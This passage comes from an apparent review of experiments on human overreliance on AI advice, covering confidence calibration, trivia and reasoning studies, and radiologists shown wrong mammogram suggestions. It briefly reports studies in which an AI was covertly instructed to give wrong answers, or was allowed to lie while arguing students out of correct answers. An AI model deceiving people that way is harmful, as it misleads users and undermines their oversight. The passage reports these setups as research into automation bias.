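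Feedback probably weakened the effect because it gave participants another way to judge themselves. They were right about 64% of the time, and seeing their mistakes pulled their confidence toward that figure and away from 80%. But feedback has to be about the person's own answer to have this effect. Li and colleagues recount that participants in the chess study became less confident in themselves when the AI got worse, because its bad advice led to more wrong joint decisions and they blamed their own ability for the results.

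### Effects on calibration

Participants' accuracy stayed at about 64% in all three rounds, so any change in their confidence also changed their calibration. Whether calibration improved depended on how their confidence compared with their accuracy and with the AI's confidence. In the second round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving toward the AI's 80% confidence took them further from their actual accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving toward its confidence improved their calibration. The other 44 were underconfident and could improve their calibration by becoming more confident, up to a point. *Beyond Awareness* (2025), a later study, also emphasizes how the user's confidence compares with the AI's.

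Among the 201 participants, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's tended to be worse calibrated, with a correlation of −0.80 between their distance from the AI's confidence and their calibration error. Arithmetic explains at least part of this result. If someone is right 64% of the time and her confidence is between 64% and the AI's 80%, moving closer to 80% necessarily makes her calibration worse.

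In the first round, the more confident participants were also slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 with the AI and was 0.03 afterwards. Neither of these later figures differs reliably from zero. If the decline is real, a manager could no longer have used confidence to pick out the better judges. But the correlation was weak to begin with, and chance may account for some of the drop.

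### Overruling the AI with the wrong confidence

Suppose an AI shows 70% confidence on half of 1,000 yes-or-no questions and 90% on the other half, and is right exactly that often. An overseer is right 64% of the time on both halves, and her errors are independent of the AI's. She goes with the answer of whichever is more confident. If she is 68% sure of each of her answers, she always defers to the AI, and 80% of the final answers are right.

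After some weeks with the system, she is 74% sure of her answers, though she is still right only 64% of the time. She now overrules the AI whenever they disagree on a question where it displays 70% confidence. She corrects 96 of the AI's 150 errors on those questions but also replaces 126 correct answers with wrong ones. Overall accuracy falls from 80% to 77%, although neither she nor the AI has become worse at the task.

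For a specialist who is better than the machine, the shift goes the other way. Say she is right 90% of the time and 90% sure, and the AI's average confidence is 80%. If her confidence drifts down to 84%, she will start deferring on questions where the AI displays 85% confidence and is right 85% of the time. In 1,000 such questions, the AI makes 150 errors. She used to correct 135 of them, while also changing 85 correct answers to wrong ones, and now she corrects none. This is the more worrying case for human oversight, but the experiment can't show whether it happens. Unlike the specialist, everyone in the second round who was more confident than the AI was also overconfident.

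In the adviser role, badly calibrated participants relied less on the AI, rejecting more of its correct answers and accepting fewer of its wrong ones. Their final answers were somewhat less accurate. The correlation between calibration error and accuracy was −0.22 in this role and −0.43 in the peer role. Li and colleagues conclude that poor calibration harms joint decisions. Low skill at the task may explain part of the correlation, because calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, and people who are bad at the task will often have both a large gap and poor results.

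Even so, people in the adviser role switched to the AI's answer in about six out of ten disagreements. Judging by how often each side was right, the AI must have been right in roughly three quarters of the disagreements, so most participants would have done better to switch more. A person can therefore become more confident in her own answers while still regularly giving them up for the AI's.

Confidence ratings also depend on when people give them. Participants' confidence was on average 7.9 points away from the AI's when they gave their first answers, and 3.0 points away when they gave their final answers after seeing its advice. If a hospital asks radiologists how sure they are only after they have read the AI's label, it will mostly record the AI's confidence.

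### Advice without a confidence figure

Most chatbots give advice without a confidence percentage. In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues had 300 people plan four events, and randomly chose about half of them to receive AI-written advice for the second and third. Everyone planned the first and last events alone. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI before and after each plan.

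The researchers conclude that advice increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The evidence that it increased confidence in the AI is fairly strong, but the evidence on self-confidence supports a narrower claim. Average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without advice, but it followed people's earlier ratings less closely among those who received advice. Compared with similar people who received no advice, participants who started out unsure ended up surer, and those who started out sure ended up less sure. This result only just reached statistical significance. It looks a little like the convergence that Li and colleagues found, although here the AI displayed no number to converge on.

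Participants who copied more of the AI's advice were more confident in themselves afterwards. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may credit themselves with what the AI supplied, much as people who have just searched the internet overestimate what they know.

These effects did not carry over to the last event, where people who had received advice were as confident in themselves as people who had not. This conflicts with the lasting shift in the income experiment, but the two set-ups differ a good deal. Forty similar questions with an AI give a person more to absorb than two plans do, and someone who has had help planning a camping trip may not think it has much bearing on how well she plans dinner parties.

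The researchers had deleted several important steps from the advice, such as making a budget or reserving a campsite. Plans written with the advice still covered more of the steps in a model answer overall, 56% compared with 44% for plans written without it. But they included only 18% of the deleted steps, compared with 25% for people working alone. People who had the advice were on average no less self-confident than anyone else, so their confidence was little indication that they had missed more of these steps.

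It is unclear whether advice also damages calibration. Among participants who chose to get advice in the first study, the more confident ones wrote less complete plans. In the second study, which assigned advice at random, advice had no detectable effect on the link between confidence and completeness. *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) reports that handing mental work to an AI impairs calibration.

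### What workers report

People in these experiments had little at stake and no professional skills to lose. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. (This is not the Lee from the pasteurization plant study.) Respondents described 936 uses and reported thinking critically in 59% of them, usually by checking the output against some standard or another source.

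They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI for the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the result. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Halving the odds would lower a 60% chance to about 43%, for example. Each extra point of self-confidence was associated with 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output with 36% higher odds. General trust in AI had no detectable association with critical thinking once the researchers accounted for these ratings.

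This fits Lee and Moray's model, in which people step in when they rate themselves highly compared with the machine. But skill could explain the link between confidence and checking just as well, so building up overseers' self-confidence might not make them check more. A lawyer who knows the case law, for example, is confident because she knows it and checks the AI's citations because she knows where to look. Making a less knowledgeable colleague more confident wouldn't give him that knowledge. The survey didn't measure participants' skill, and Lee and colleagues say it doesn't establish causes.

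Causation could also run the other way. People who check an AI's work find mistakes, and may trust it less as a result. Or they may save their checking for tasks that the AI does badly, in which case checking less on other tasks is sensible.

In the first of Colombatto's two studies, participants could accept or decline advice, and those who declined gained the most confidence in themselves. In the second, the researchers decided who would get advice, and people without it showed no such gain. The gain in the first study seems to have depended on turning the advice down, so that study alone could mislead readers into thinking that working without AI builds self-confidence.

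The survey also relied on self-reports, and respondents sometimes confused making less effort with thinking less critically, especially when they were happy with the output. They answered at a single point in time, so the survey can't show whether anyone had become less critical or less skilled since starting to use AI. The researchers also didn't know which of the 936 outputs contained errors, so they couldn't tell whether people who reported careful checking had missed serious mistakes, or whether people who reported none had any mistakes to find.

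## Experiments in which people were given wrong AI answers

To test whether people notice an AI's mistakes, researchers have to know where the mistakes are. Lee and colleagues didn't know this when they surveyed workers. Other researchers arrange for an AI to be wrong on particular questions and record who follows its advice.

Researchers learn much less about reliance from correct advice than from wrong advice, because a person who copies every answer from an accurate AI hands in the same answers as a person who works out each problem and agrees with the AI. Copying may also be sensible, as it was for the overseer in the worked example above, so counting it as over-reliance would mean treating her good judgment as a mistake.

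Giving participants wrong advice only partly settles whether deferring to it was a failure, because they don't know the advice is wrong. It also depends on what they could have noticed. Someone asked about a film she barely remembers can notice that she doesn't know the answer, while someone with a logic puzzle in front of her can check the AI's answer against the puzzle.

### Film questions and "I don't know"

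In five experiments for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and Asenath's pet in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The researchers chose details that people had probably written little about online, so that a language model would tend to make something up. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always did. At different times it gave Asenath a monkey, a falcon and a dove, when she has a cat. Participants could always leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

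In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined 6%. The model failed to reply to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded answers. This time, people without AI declined 44% and people with access to it declined 3%.

The third experiment also measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among participants with no money at stake, those working alone reported an average confidence of 29.6 and got 28% of the questions right. Those with access to AI reported 75.9 and got 10% right.

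The experiment's design partly created this gap between confidence and accuracy, because the researchers chose questions that the AI gets wrong. If an AI is right about three quarters of the time on the questions people usually ask it, 76% confidence in its answers is reasonable overall and far too high only on questions like these. But people working alone recognised that the questions were hard, while people with access to the AI showed little sign of recognising this.

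The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions in the last three experiments. The figures for wrong answers are the total minus the other two figures, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Experiment | Money at stake | AI available | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | No | 28 | 17 | 55 |
| Third | No | Yes | 10 | 1 | 89 |
| Third | Yes | No | 33 | 21 | 46 |
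| Third | Yes | Yes | 17 | 2 | 81 |
| Fourth | No | No | 28 | 32 | 40 |
| Fourth | No | Yes | 11 | 2 | 88 |
| Fourth | Yes | No | 27 | 41 | 32 |
| Fourth | Yes | Yes | 16 | 8 | 76 |
| Fifth | No | No | 27 | 35 | 38 |
| Fifth | No | Yes | 7 | 1 | 92 |
| Fifth | Yes | No | 27 | 39 | 34 |
| Fifth | Yes | Yes | 14 | 7 | 79 |

When no money was at stake, the AI's wrong answers reduced the number of right answers people gave by between 17 and 20 in every 100. The AI therefore did more than fill gaps in people's knowledge, which would only have turned some "I don't know" answers into wrong ones. Some of the lost right answers would have been lucky guesses, since a question about the colour of a uniform has few plausible answers, but people also gave up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

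The unpaid groups with AI were right between 7% and 11% of the time, about as often as if they had copied every AI answer. By the researchers' answer key, one or two of the 18 recorded AI answers were acceptable, depending on how strictly one marks an answer that describes a uniform as white with blue trim. A participant who always copied would have been right between 6% and 11% of the time.

In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it. Participants with no money at stake declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% among those who saw no AI answer. So the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI, which might have committed them to using its reply. A radiologist whose screen already shows a label is in much the same position. Accepting the label closes the case, when a colleague might have taken a second look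 at the scan if she had written that she couldn't tell.

### Paying people to be right

In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering pays only if the participant is more likely to be right than wrong.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would lead people to decline more often and that access to AI would weaken this effect. This preregistered prediction failed in all three experiments. In the third, payment did not significantly change how often people declined, with or without AI. The researchers suspected that participants had forgotten about the money, so in the fourth they reminded them before every question. Payment then increased declining by nine percentage points among people without AI and by six among people with it. The difference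 between these increases was not significant. The comparison is a little awkward because the six-point rise, from 2% to 8%, is small in points but more than a fourfold increase.

Payment made people rely on the AI less. In the fourth experiment, paid participants asked for its advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. In all three experiments, paid participants with AI gave more correct answers than unpaid ones. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgment, not their capacity to do so. Under the payment rule, participants with AI would still have lost an average of 36 to 39 cents, compared with 3 to 7 cents for those working alone.

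### Reasoning problems with a secretly unreliable AI

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven problems whose answers they could check for themselves. The problems were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

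Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each time with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% of the problems on which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those on which it was set to be wrong. The last two figures include the nearly half of problems on which people chose not to consult it.

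Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person uses the AI to help with her own reasoning. According to accounts of their work, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time in the first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three experiments, which included groups that worked under a time limit or for money. Across all three, participants rejected the wrong answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1% of the time.

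Participants in the first experiment who consulted the chatbot rejected about 20% of its wrong answers and 7.3% of its correct ones. As overseers, they would have been somewhat selective but would have missed most errors.

The 80% figure exaggerates the AI's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who had already concluded that the ball costs 10 cents, and then saw the chatbot give the same answer, would count as having surrendered. Without AI, people got 54% of the problems wrong. If those who consulted the chatbot would have done equally well alone, its wrong answers caused about 27 more errors in every 100 problems on which they consulted it, and most of the 80 errors they let through would have happened without it. If the people who consulted it were weaker at the problems than the others, it caused even fewer of the errors.

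Access to the chatbot also improved average performance, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Participants with access solved about 51% of the problems overall, compared with 46% for those without it. By the same figures, access to an AI would do more harm than good only if the AI were right less than about 36% of the time. An organisation that measured only its staff's overall accuracy could therefore see an improvement while the staff were missing most of the AI's errors.

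People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, as Lee and Moray's model would predict. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem that everyone had to solve without AI, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But people in a hurry are less likely to find the right answer even if they distrust the AI's. Among participants who used the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3% of the problems when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

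### Feedback and incentives

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong AI advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without money or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad and not just more suspicious.

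Participants with money and feedback were still right much less often when the AI was set to be wrong (45.5%) than on the problem without AI (64.2%). They lost about 19 points, compared with about 12 in the other group. The baseline comes from one problem per person, so the difference between the two losses may be due to chance. But the results don't suggest that money and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice, because people improved at least as much on the problem they solved alone.

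The experiment also can't show whether the money or the feedback helped. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested feedback without paying for accuracy. In one of its four experiments, psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI instructed to argue for a particular answer. The AI was right in the first four discussions for some students and wrong in all four for others. In the fifth, it always argued against whichever of the student's correct answers they had been most confident in.

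| AI's record in the first four discussions | Students who gave up their correct answer, with feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The AI's record made no significant difference when students got no feedback. Students who did get feedback learned to resist an AI that had misled them, but two thirds of those whose AI had proved reliable let it talk them out of an answer they had been about 95% sure of. This is a problem for oversight because most overseers work with systems that are usually right, and they will learn this from accurate feedback. The AI in this experiment was arguing to win and was allowed to lie, unlike most AI systems used at work. It persuaded far fewer people when it stated an answer without discussion.

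Bonuses without feedback have had mixed results elsewhere. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a fixed bonus reduced average reliance on AI advice from 0.505 to 0.130, on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also reduced reliance from 0.734 to 0.297 on tasks that the AI did better than people. Some participants said they had solved tasks themselves just to get the bonus, even when they thought the AI was right. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), bonuses for accuracy did not appear to reduce human raters' over-reliance on AI assistance. On items that the model got wrong, though, the bonuses raised the accuracy of raters who worked without AI from 61.4% to 67.1%.

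People who are paid to disagree with an AI will also reject its good advice. Paying them for correct answers helps only if they have some way of telling when the AI is wrong.

### Higher confidence, less use of one's own judgment

In both the film and the reasoning experiments, people who gave up their own judgment reported more confidence. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, average confidence was 77.0% among people with the chatbot and 65.3% among people without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among people whose chatbot was set to be wrong more often. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each problem and were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong.

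These ratings measured participants' confidence in the answer they gave, which was often the AI's. Someone who is 76% sure that a cartoon turtle is grey because an AI told her so may not trust her own memory for films any more than before, so the ratings don't show that AI increased people's self-trust. How participants used their own judgment is better evidence. They stopped saying "I don't know" and gave up correct answers, so by Zagzebski's definition they had less self-trust on these questions, even though they reported greater confidence.

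People's confidence before they see the advice is more useful. In all four experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who had been surer of their first answer were harder to persuade. Based on results from all four, the researchers estimate that a false argument from an AI would persuade 82% of people who were 50% sure of a correct answer, and 60% of people who were 90% sure. Confidence made less difference for people whose first answer was wrong.

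### From volunteers to overseers

The participants in these experiments were students, other laboratory volunteers and people recruited online. The film experiments offered a base payment of 30 pence, and a mistake cost at most 10 cents. A doctor who misses a tumour has far more to lose, and the results on incentives suggest that higher stakes would make her more careful, though perhaps not careful enough. She also has expertise that the volunteers lacked, so experiments that give wrong advice to trained mammogram readers are a better guide to her behaviour.

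The participants were answering questions, not overseeing an AI, and the researchers did not train them to look for its errors. People who have learned how a system tends to fail might catch more of its mistakes. The errors were also far more common than in most workplaces, which could affect the results either way. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, while someone who has seen a system succeed hundreds of times may hardly look at its next answer.

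The model in the film experiments was also weak. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same six questions to newer models in July 2026, ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to five of them. Copying the original model badly lowered participants' scores, but participants who copied ChatGPT-5.5 every time would have been right 83% of the time, about three times as often as people working alone. The researchers say it is untested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct.

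Better models still make mistakes, and these can be harder to spot. All three of the newer models the researchers tried gave a wrong answer when asked which vehicle Monica, a character in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*, drives. She drives a Toyota Aygo, but ChatGPT-5.5 answered that she rides a scooter, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered that she has no car of her own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a different Toyota and cited an online database of cars in films. A person who had seen the previous five answers turn out to be right would have had little reason to doubt the sixth unless she remembered the car.

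None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session, so they can't show whether relying on AI reduces skill over time. Participants who were paid to be accurate recovered some of the accuracy they had lost because of the AI, which suggests that they still had abilities they weren't using. People who have relied on a system for years may have less of that ability left.

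## Mammogram readers shown wrong AI suggestions

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Screening programmes offer one to women without symptoms, and radiologists use the images to decide whom to recall for more tests. Many radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) scale. A 1 means nothing to report, a 2 a benign finding, a 3 a probably benign one, a 4 a suspicious one and a 5 a highly suspicious one. A 0 means more images are needed. The grade largely determines what happens next, though it isn't a diagnosis. After a 2, a woman normally goes home, while after a 4, doctors consider a biopsy.

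European guidelines call for two radiologists to read every screening mammogram independently (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012, *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*). AI can mark suspicious areas or suggest a grade while a radiologist reads, replace one of the two readers, or pick out low-risk mammograms that no radiologist will look at. Most experiments on wrong suggestions test radiologists who see the AI's marks or grade as they read.

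In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the researchers had prepared but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Average time reading mammograms | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
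|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A reader who copied every AI suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. Inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time and very experienced readers about 71%, so even the very experienced readers' checking improved on copying by only about one percentage point.

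Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without AI suggestions, so the 60-point gap in the inexperienced group combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. In a later study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), residents (doctors training as radiologists) with 3 to 12 months' experience of breast imaging gave the same grade as experts 46.6% of the time when working alone. If Dratsch's beginners were about as accurate without AI, right suggestions raised their accuracy by roughly 33 points and wrong ones lowered it by roughly 27.

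The review *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures to clinical practice, because the AI system was simulated. The system's suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

### Better perception or stronger self-trust

The very experienced readers may have resisted wrong suggestions because they saw more in the images, or because they gave more weight to what they saw. A simple model can separate the two. Suppose a reader judges a share *s* of the mammograms for herself and is right about a share *a* of those. On the rest she copies the suggestion. Then:

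accuracy with right suggestions = (1 − s) + s × a

accuracy with wrong suggestions = s × a

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 1 − s, the share she copies. For the inexperienced group this is 60%, so they judged 40% of the mammograms for themselves and got 49% of those right. The very experienced group judged 63% for themselves and got 72% of those right. On this model, the very experienced readers copied less and were more accurate when they judged for themselves, and the two differences mattered about equally. An inexperienced reader would have been right in 29% of the cases with wrong suggestions if she had matched only the very experienced group's accuracy, and in 31% if she had matched only their lower rate of copying.

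The model assumes that readers copy the AI's suggestion as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Real readers probably depart from a suggestion more often when they can see something that contradicts it. Veterans see more contradictions, so better perception alone could make them look more independent. The study also included only five veterans.

Dratsch and colleagues measured confidence and found that the inexperienced readers were less confident in their own grades than the other two groups. The inexperienced readers gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own grading a median of two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Under Lee and Moray's model of trust and self-confidence, people with such ratings would nearly always leave the decision to the machine. These readers had some reason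 to rate themselves low, but nine was too high for a system that was right on 38 of 50 mammograms. Because they had both low confidence and low skill, we can't tell from the ratings which led them to follow wrong suggestions.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers at three levels of experience checked brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, with and without AI. Working alone, all three groups correctly rated 60% to 63% of the scans on which the AI raised a false alarm as unremarkable. When shown the false alarms, the least experienced readers rated only 23% unremarkable and the middle group 47%, while the most experienced stayed at 63%.

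Since the groups did equally well alone, the veterans' advantage seems to come from self-trust, but skill may also have contributed. One of the false alarms was an infundibulum, a harmless widening where one artery branches off another. A beginner reading alone can give the right answer without noticing it, but once the AI has pointed it out, she has to recognize it as harmless. Each percentage also comes from only 30 readings.

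Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan had six breast radiologists grade 200 mammograms alone, then with an AI's grades, and then with the grades plus heatmaps showing the parts of the image that most influenced the AI (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI can mislead radiologists*, 2026). The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's grades by one category. Readers followed a shifted grade 36.1% of the time when they saw it before making their own decision. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct grade to the wrong one in 33.9% of cases.

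Making their own reading first therefore did little to protect the radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. They had already graded the image correctly, so this was strong automation bias, a failure to act on a judgment already made. The least experienced pair of readers gave way to the AI in 38.3% of cases and the most experienced pair in 28.3%. With heatmaps, both kinds of error fell by about half. However, the radiologists always saw the heatmaps last, after they had read the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

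### Cancers the AI doesn't mark

The experienced readers in Dratsch's study were particularly good at resisting suggestions that were too high. They averaged 1.2 on the study's measure of bias in these cases, compared with 4.0 for the beginners. A reader who follows such a suggestion may send a healthy woman for a biopsy. Experience seems to offer less protection against following an AI that has missed a tumour, which leaves the woman's cancer untreated.

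Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, assessed the same ones with a commercial AI that marks suspicious areas. In 14 cases the AI had missed a cancer. The median reader found 71% of these cancers when reading alone and 39% with the AI.

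In another 14 cases, the AI marked areas on the mammograms of women without cancer. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these women with the AI, compared with 21% without it. Each AI mark carries a suspicion score out of 100, and low scores may have reassured readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI's three marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, but only two did with it.

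Readers recalled fewer women in the second round in both sets of cases. Some of this drop could come from reading the mammograms again, and a group that read twice without AI would have shown how much. But Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the readers' eye movements changed only in cases where the AI was wrong, which suggests that the AI was at least partly responsible for the drop.

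When the AI had missed the cancer, readers fixated on fewer points per second, 0.44 compared with 0.47 without AI. This fits weak automation bias, in which a person never takes in the evidence against the machine. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an earlier eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast, where an unmarked tumour would be. Still, a 6% drop in the rate of fixations seems small compared with the number of cancers missed. Some readers may have looked at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it.

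American radiologists had a similar experience with computer-aided detection (CAD), an older technology that also marks suspicious areas. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began paying more for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women with or without CAD.

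The researchers also found that 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues mention an earlier finding that readers were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked, which could explain the difference.

The researchers advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. Radiologists often used CAD at one clinic and not at another, so the patients screened with and without it may have differed. The 107 radiologists read 45,990 mammograms without CAD. If cancer was as common among those women as in the whole study, there were about 230 cancers, and the gap between the two percentages amounts to about 15 cancers.

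### Residents who learn with AI

In Cîrlig's study, ten residents graded 223 breasts on their own. Four weeks later, they saw the same images again, along with their first grades and an AI's output. They changed their grade in 9.7% of readings. Their confidence rose in 16.7% of readings and fell in 2.6%. Exact agreement with the experts rose from 46.6% to 47.6%, which could easily be chance, so overall the residents became more confident without becoming much more accurate.

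With the AI, the residents did improve at the boundary that matters most for patients, between grades 4 or 5 and lower grades. Of the breasts that experts graded 4 or 5, the residents gave 72.0% a 4 or 5 when working alone and 82.3% with the AI. Among the changed grades, 131 moved closer to the experts' grades and 80 moved further away.

In 325 readings the residents changed only their confidence, and in 83% of these they said they did so because they trusted the AI over their first judgment. Yet the AI analysed only ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, while the residents also had tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in layers. Having information that the AI lacks is one of Lange's reasons for not deferring to it. Like Taib's readers, the residents did no second reading without AI for comparison, so rereading may explain some of their added confidence.

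Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, studied eight residents in Brescia, Italy, who scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients' chest X-rays on a scale from 0 to 18. Each resident scored 50 X-rays without AI, 50 with AI available at the click of a button, and 50 with the AI's scores always on screen. Residents made smaller errors with AI and agreed more with one another. People who consult the same source tend to give similar answers, so the extra agreement isn't necessarily a sign of learning.

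The researchers counted an AI error of more than two points as a failure. When the AI's error was slightly above two points, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with it. Once the AI's error exceeded three points, the residents' average error levelled off at just under three. The residents could evidently tell when a score was badly wrong, but they accepted smaller errors.

The study measured how residents responded to wrong scores, which the researchers regard as a sign of whether deskilling might follow. Despite its title, it didn't measure deskilling itself. Finding out whether AI helped or hindered the residents' learning would require comparing their unaided scoring after months of training with AI to that of residents who had trained without AI.

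### Results in screening programmes

Radiologists and AI together do well in real screening programmes. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial of nearly 55,000 women in Stockholm from 2021 to 2022, one radiologist plus an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. In Britain, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) used past mammograms from 50,000 women and had 22 readers arbitrate disagreements. Replacing the second reader with AI was no worse than using two humans, within a margin of five percentage points.

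*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms and followed the women for 39 months. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers, and the first human reader detected 43.7%. Adding a system like this to a team of radiologists can raise the number of cancers found even if the radiologists miss every cancer the AI misses, so these results are weak evidence about whether radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

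Radiologists in the screening studies also made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI suggestions. In the Stockholm trial, clinicians recalled 4.6% of women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist, DOTmed reports. In the British study, arbitrators overruled the AI on some women who were later found to have cancer, and the AI had marked the correct location in about half of these cases.

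Radiologists follow AI too much in experiments and too little in screening. This may be because the AI in Stockholm worked as an independent reader, so the radiologists didn't start from its answer. They also knew that most women who are flagged don't have cancer, which makes a flag from only one reader easy to dismiss. Dismissing false alarms may be good practice for resisting an AI's wrong marks, but it doesn't train them to find a tumour that the AI left unmarked.

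### Unaided reading after long use of AI

Taib's readers still had their skill but used it less well when working with the AI. They had found 71% of the same cancers alone only six weeks earlier and had little experience of working with AI, so following a wrong suggestion is not evidence of lost skill.

To show a loss of skill, researchers would have to compare how well radiologists read alone before and after long use of AI, as researchers in Poland did with doctors who perform colonoscopies. None of the mammography experiments described here did this. The readers in Taib's, Pesapane's and Cîrlig's experiments all worked alone first and then with AI, and those in Dratsch's never worked alone.

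The median radiologist of Lehman's 107 used CAD for 93% of mammograms. When they read without it, the group caught 89.6% of cancers, compared with 87.3% for all readings without CAD, including those by radiologists who never used it. These figures show no sign that CAD had weakened their skill. But the radiologists who used CAD least probably did most of the unaided readings, and nobody had measured how well any of them read before they started using it.

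CAD may also have been too unreliable to cause much deskilling. Lehman and colleagues estimate that, even on the most optimistic view, CAD would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, so radiologists had to keep judging the marks for themselves. Newer systems leave radiologists less to judge. In a Spanish study that Ridley (2026) describes in *Week in Review*, radiologists read only about a third of the examinations because the protocol excluded those the AI considered low-risk, and the cancer detection rate rose by 15%. Radiologists who work this way for years will get little practice at finding cancers in the mammograms that the AI excludes.

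## Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

Researchers in Poland measured how well doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, before and after AI became part of their routine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. She looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, a type that can turn into cancer. She can usually remove polyps during the same procedure.

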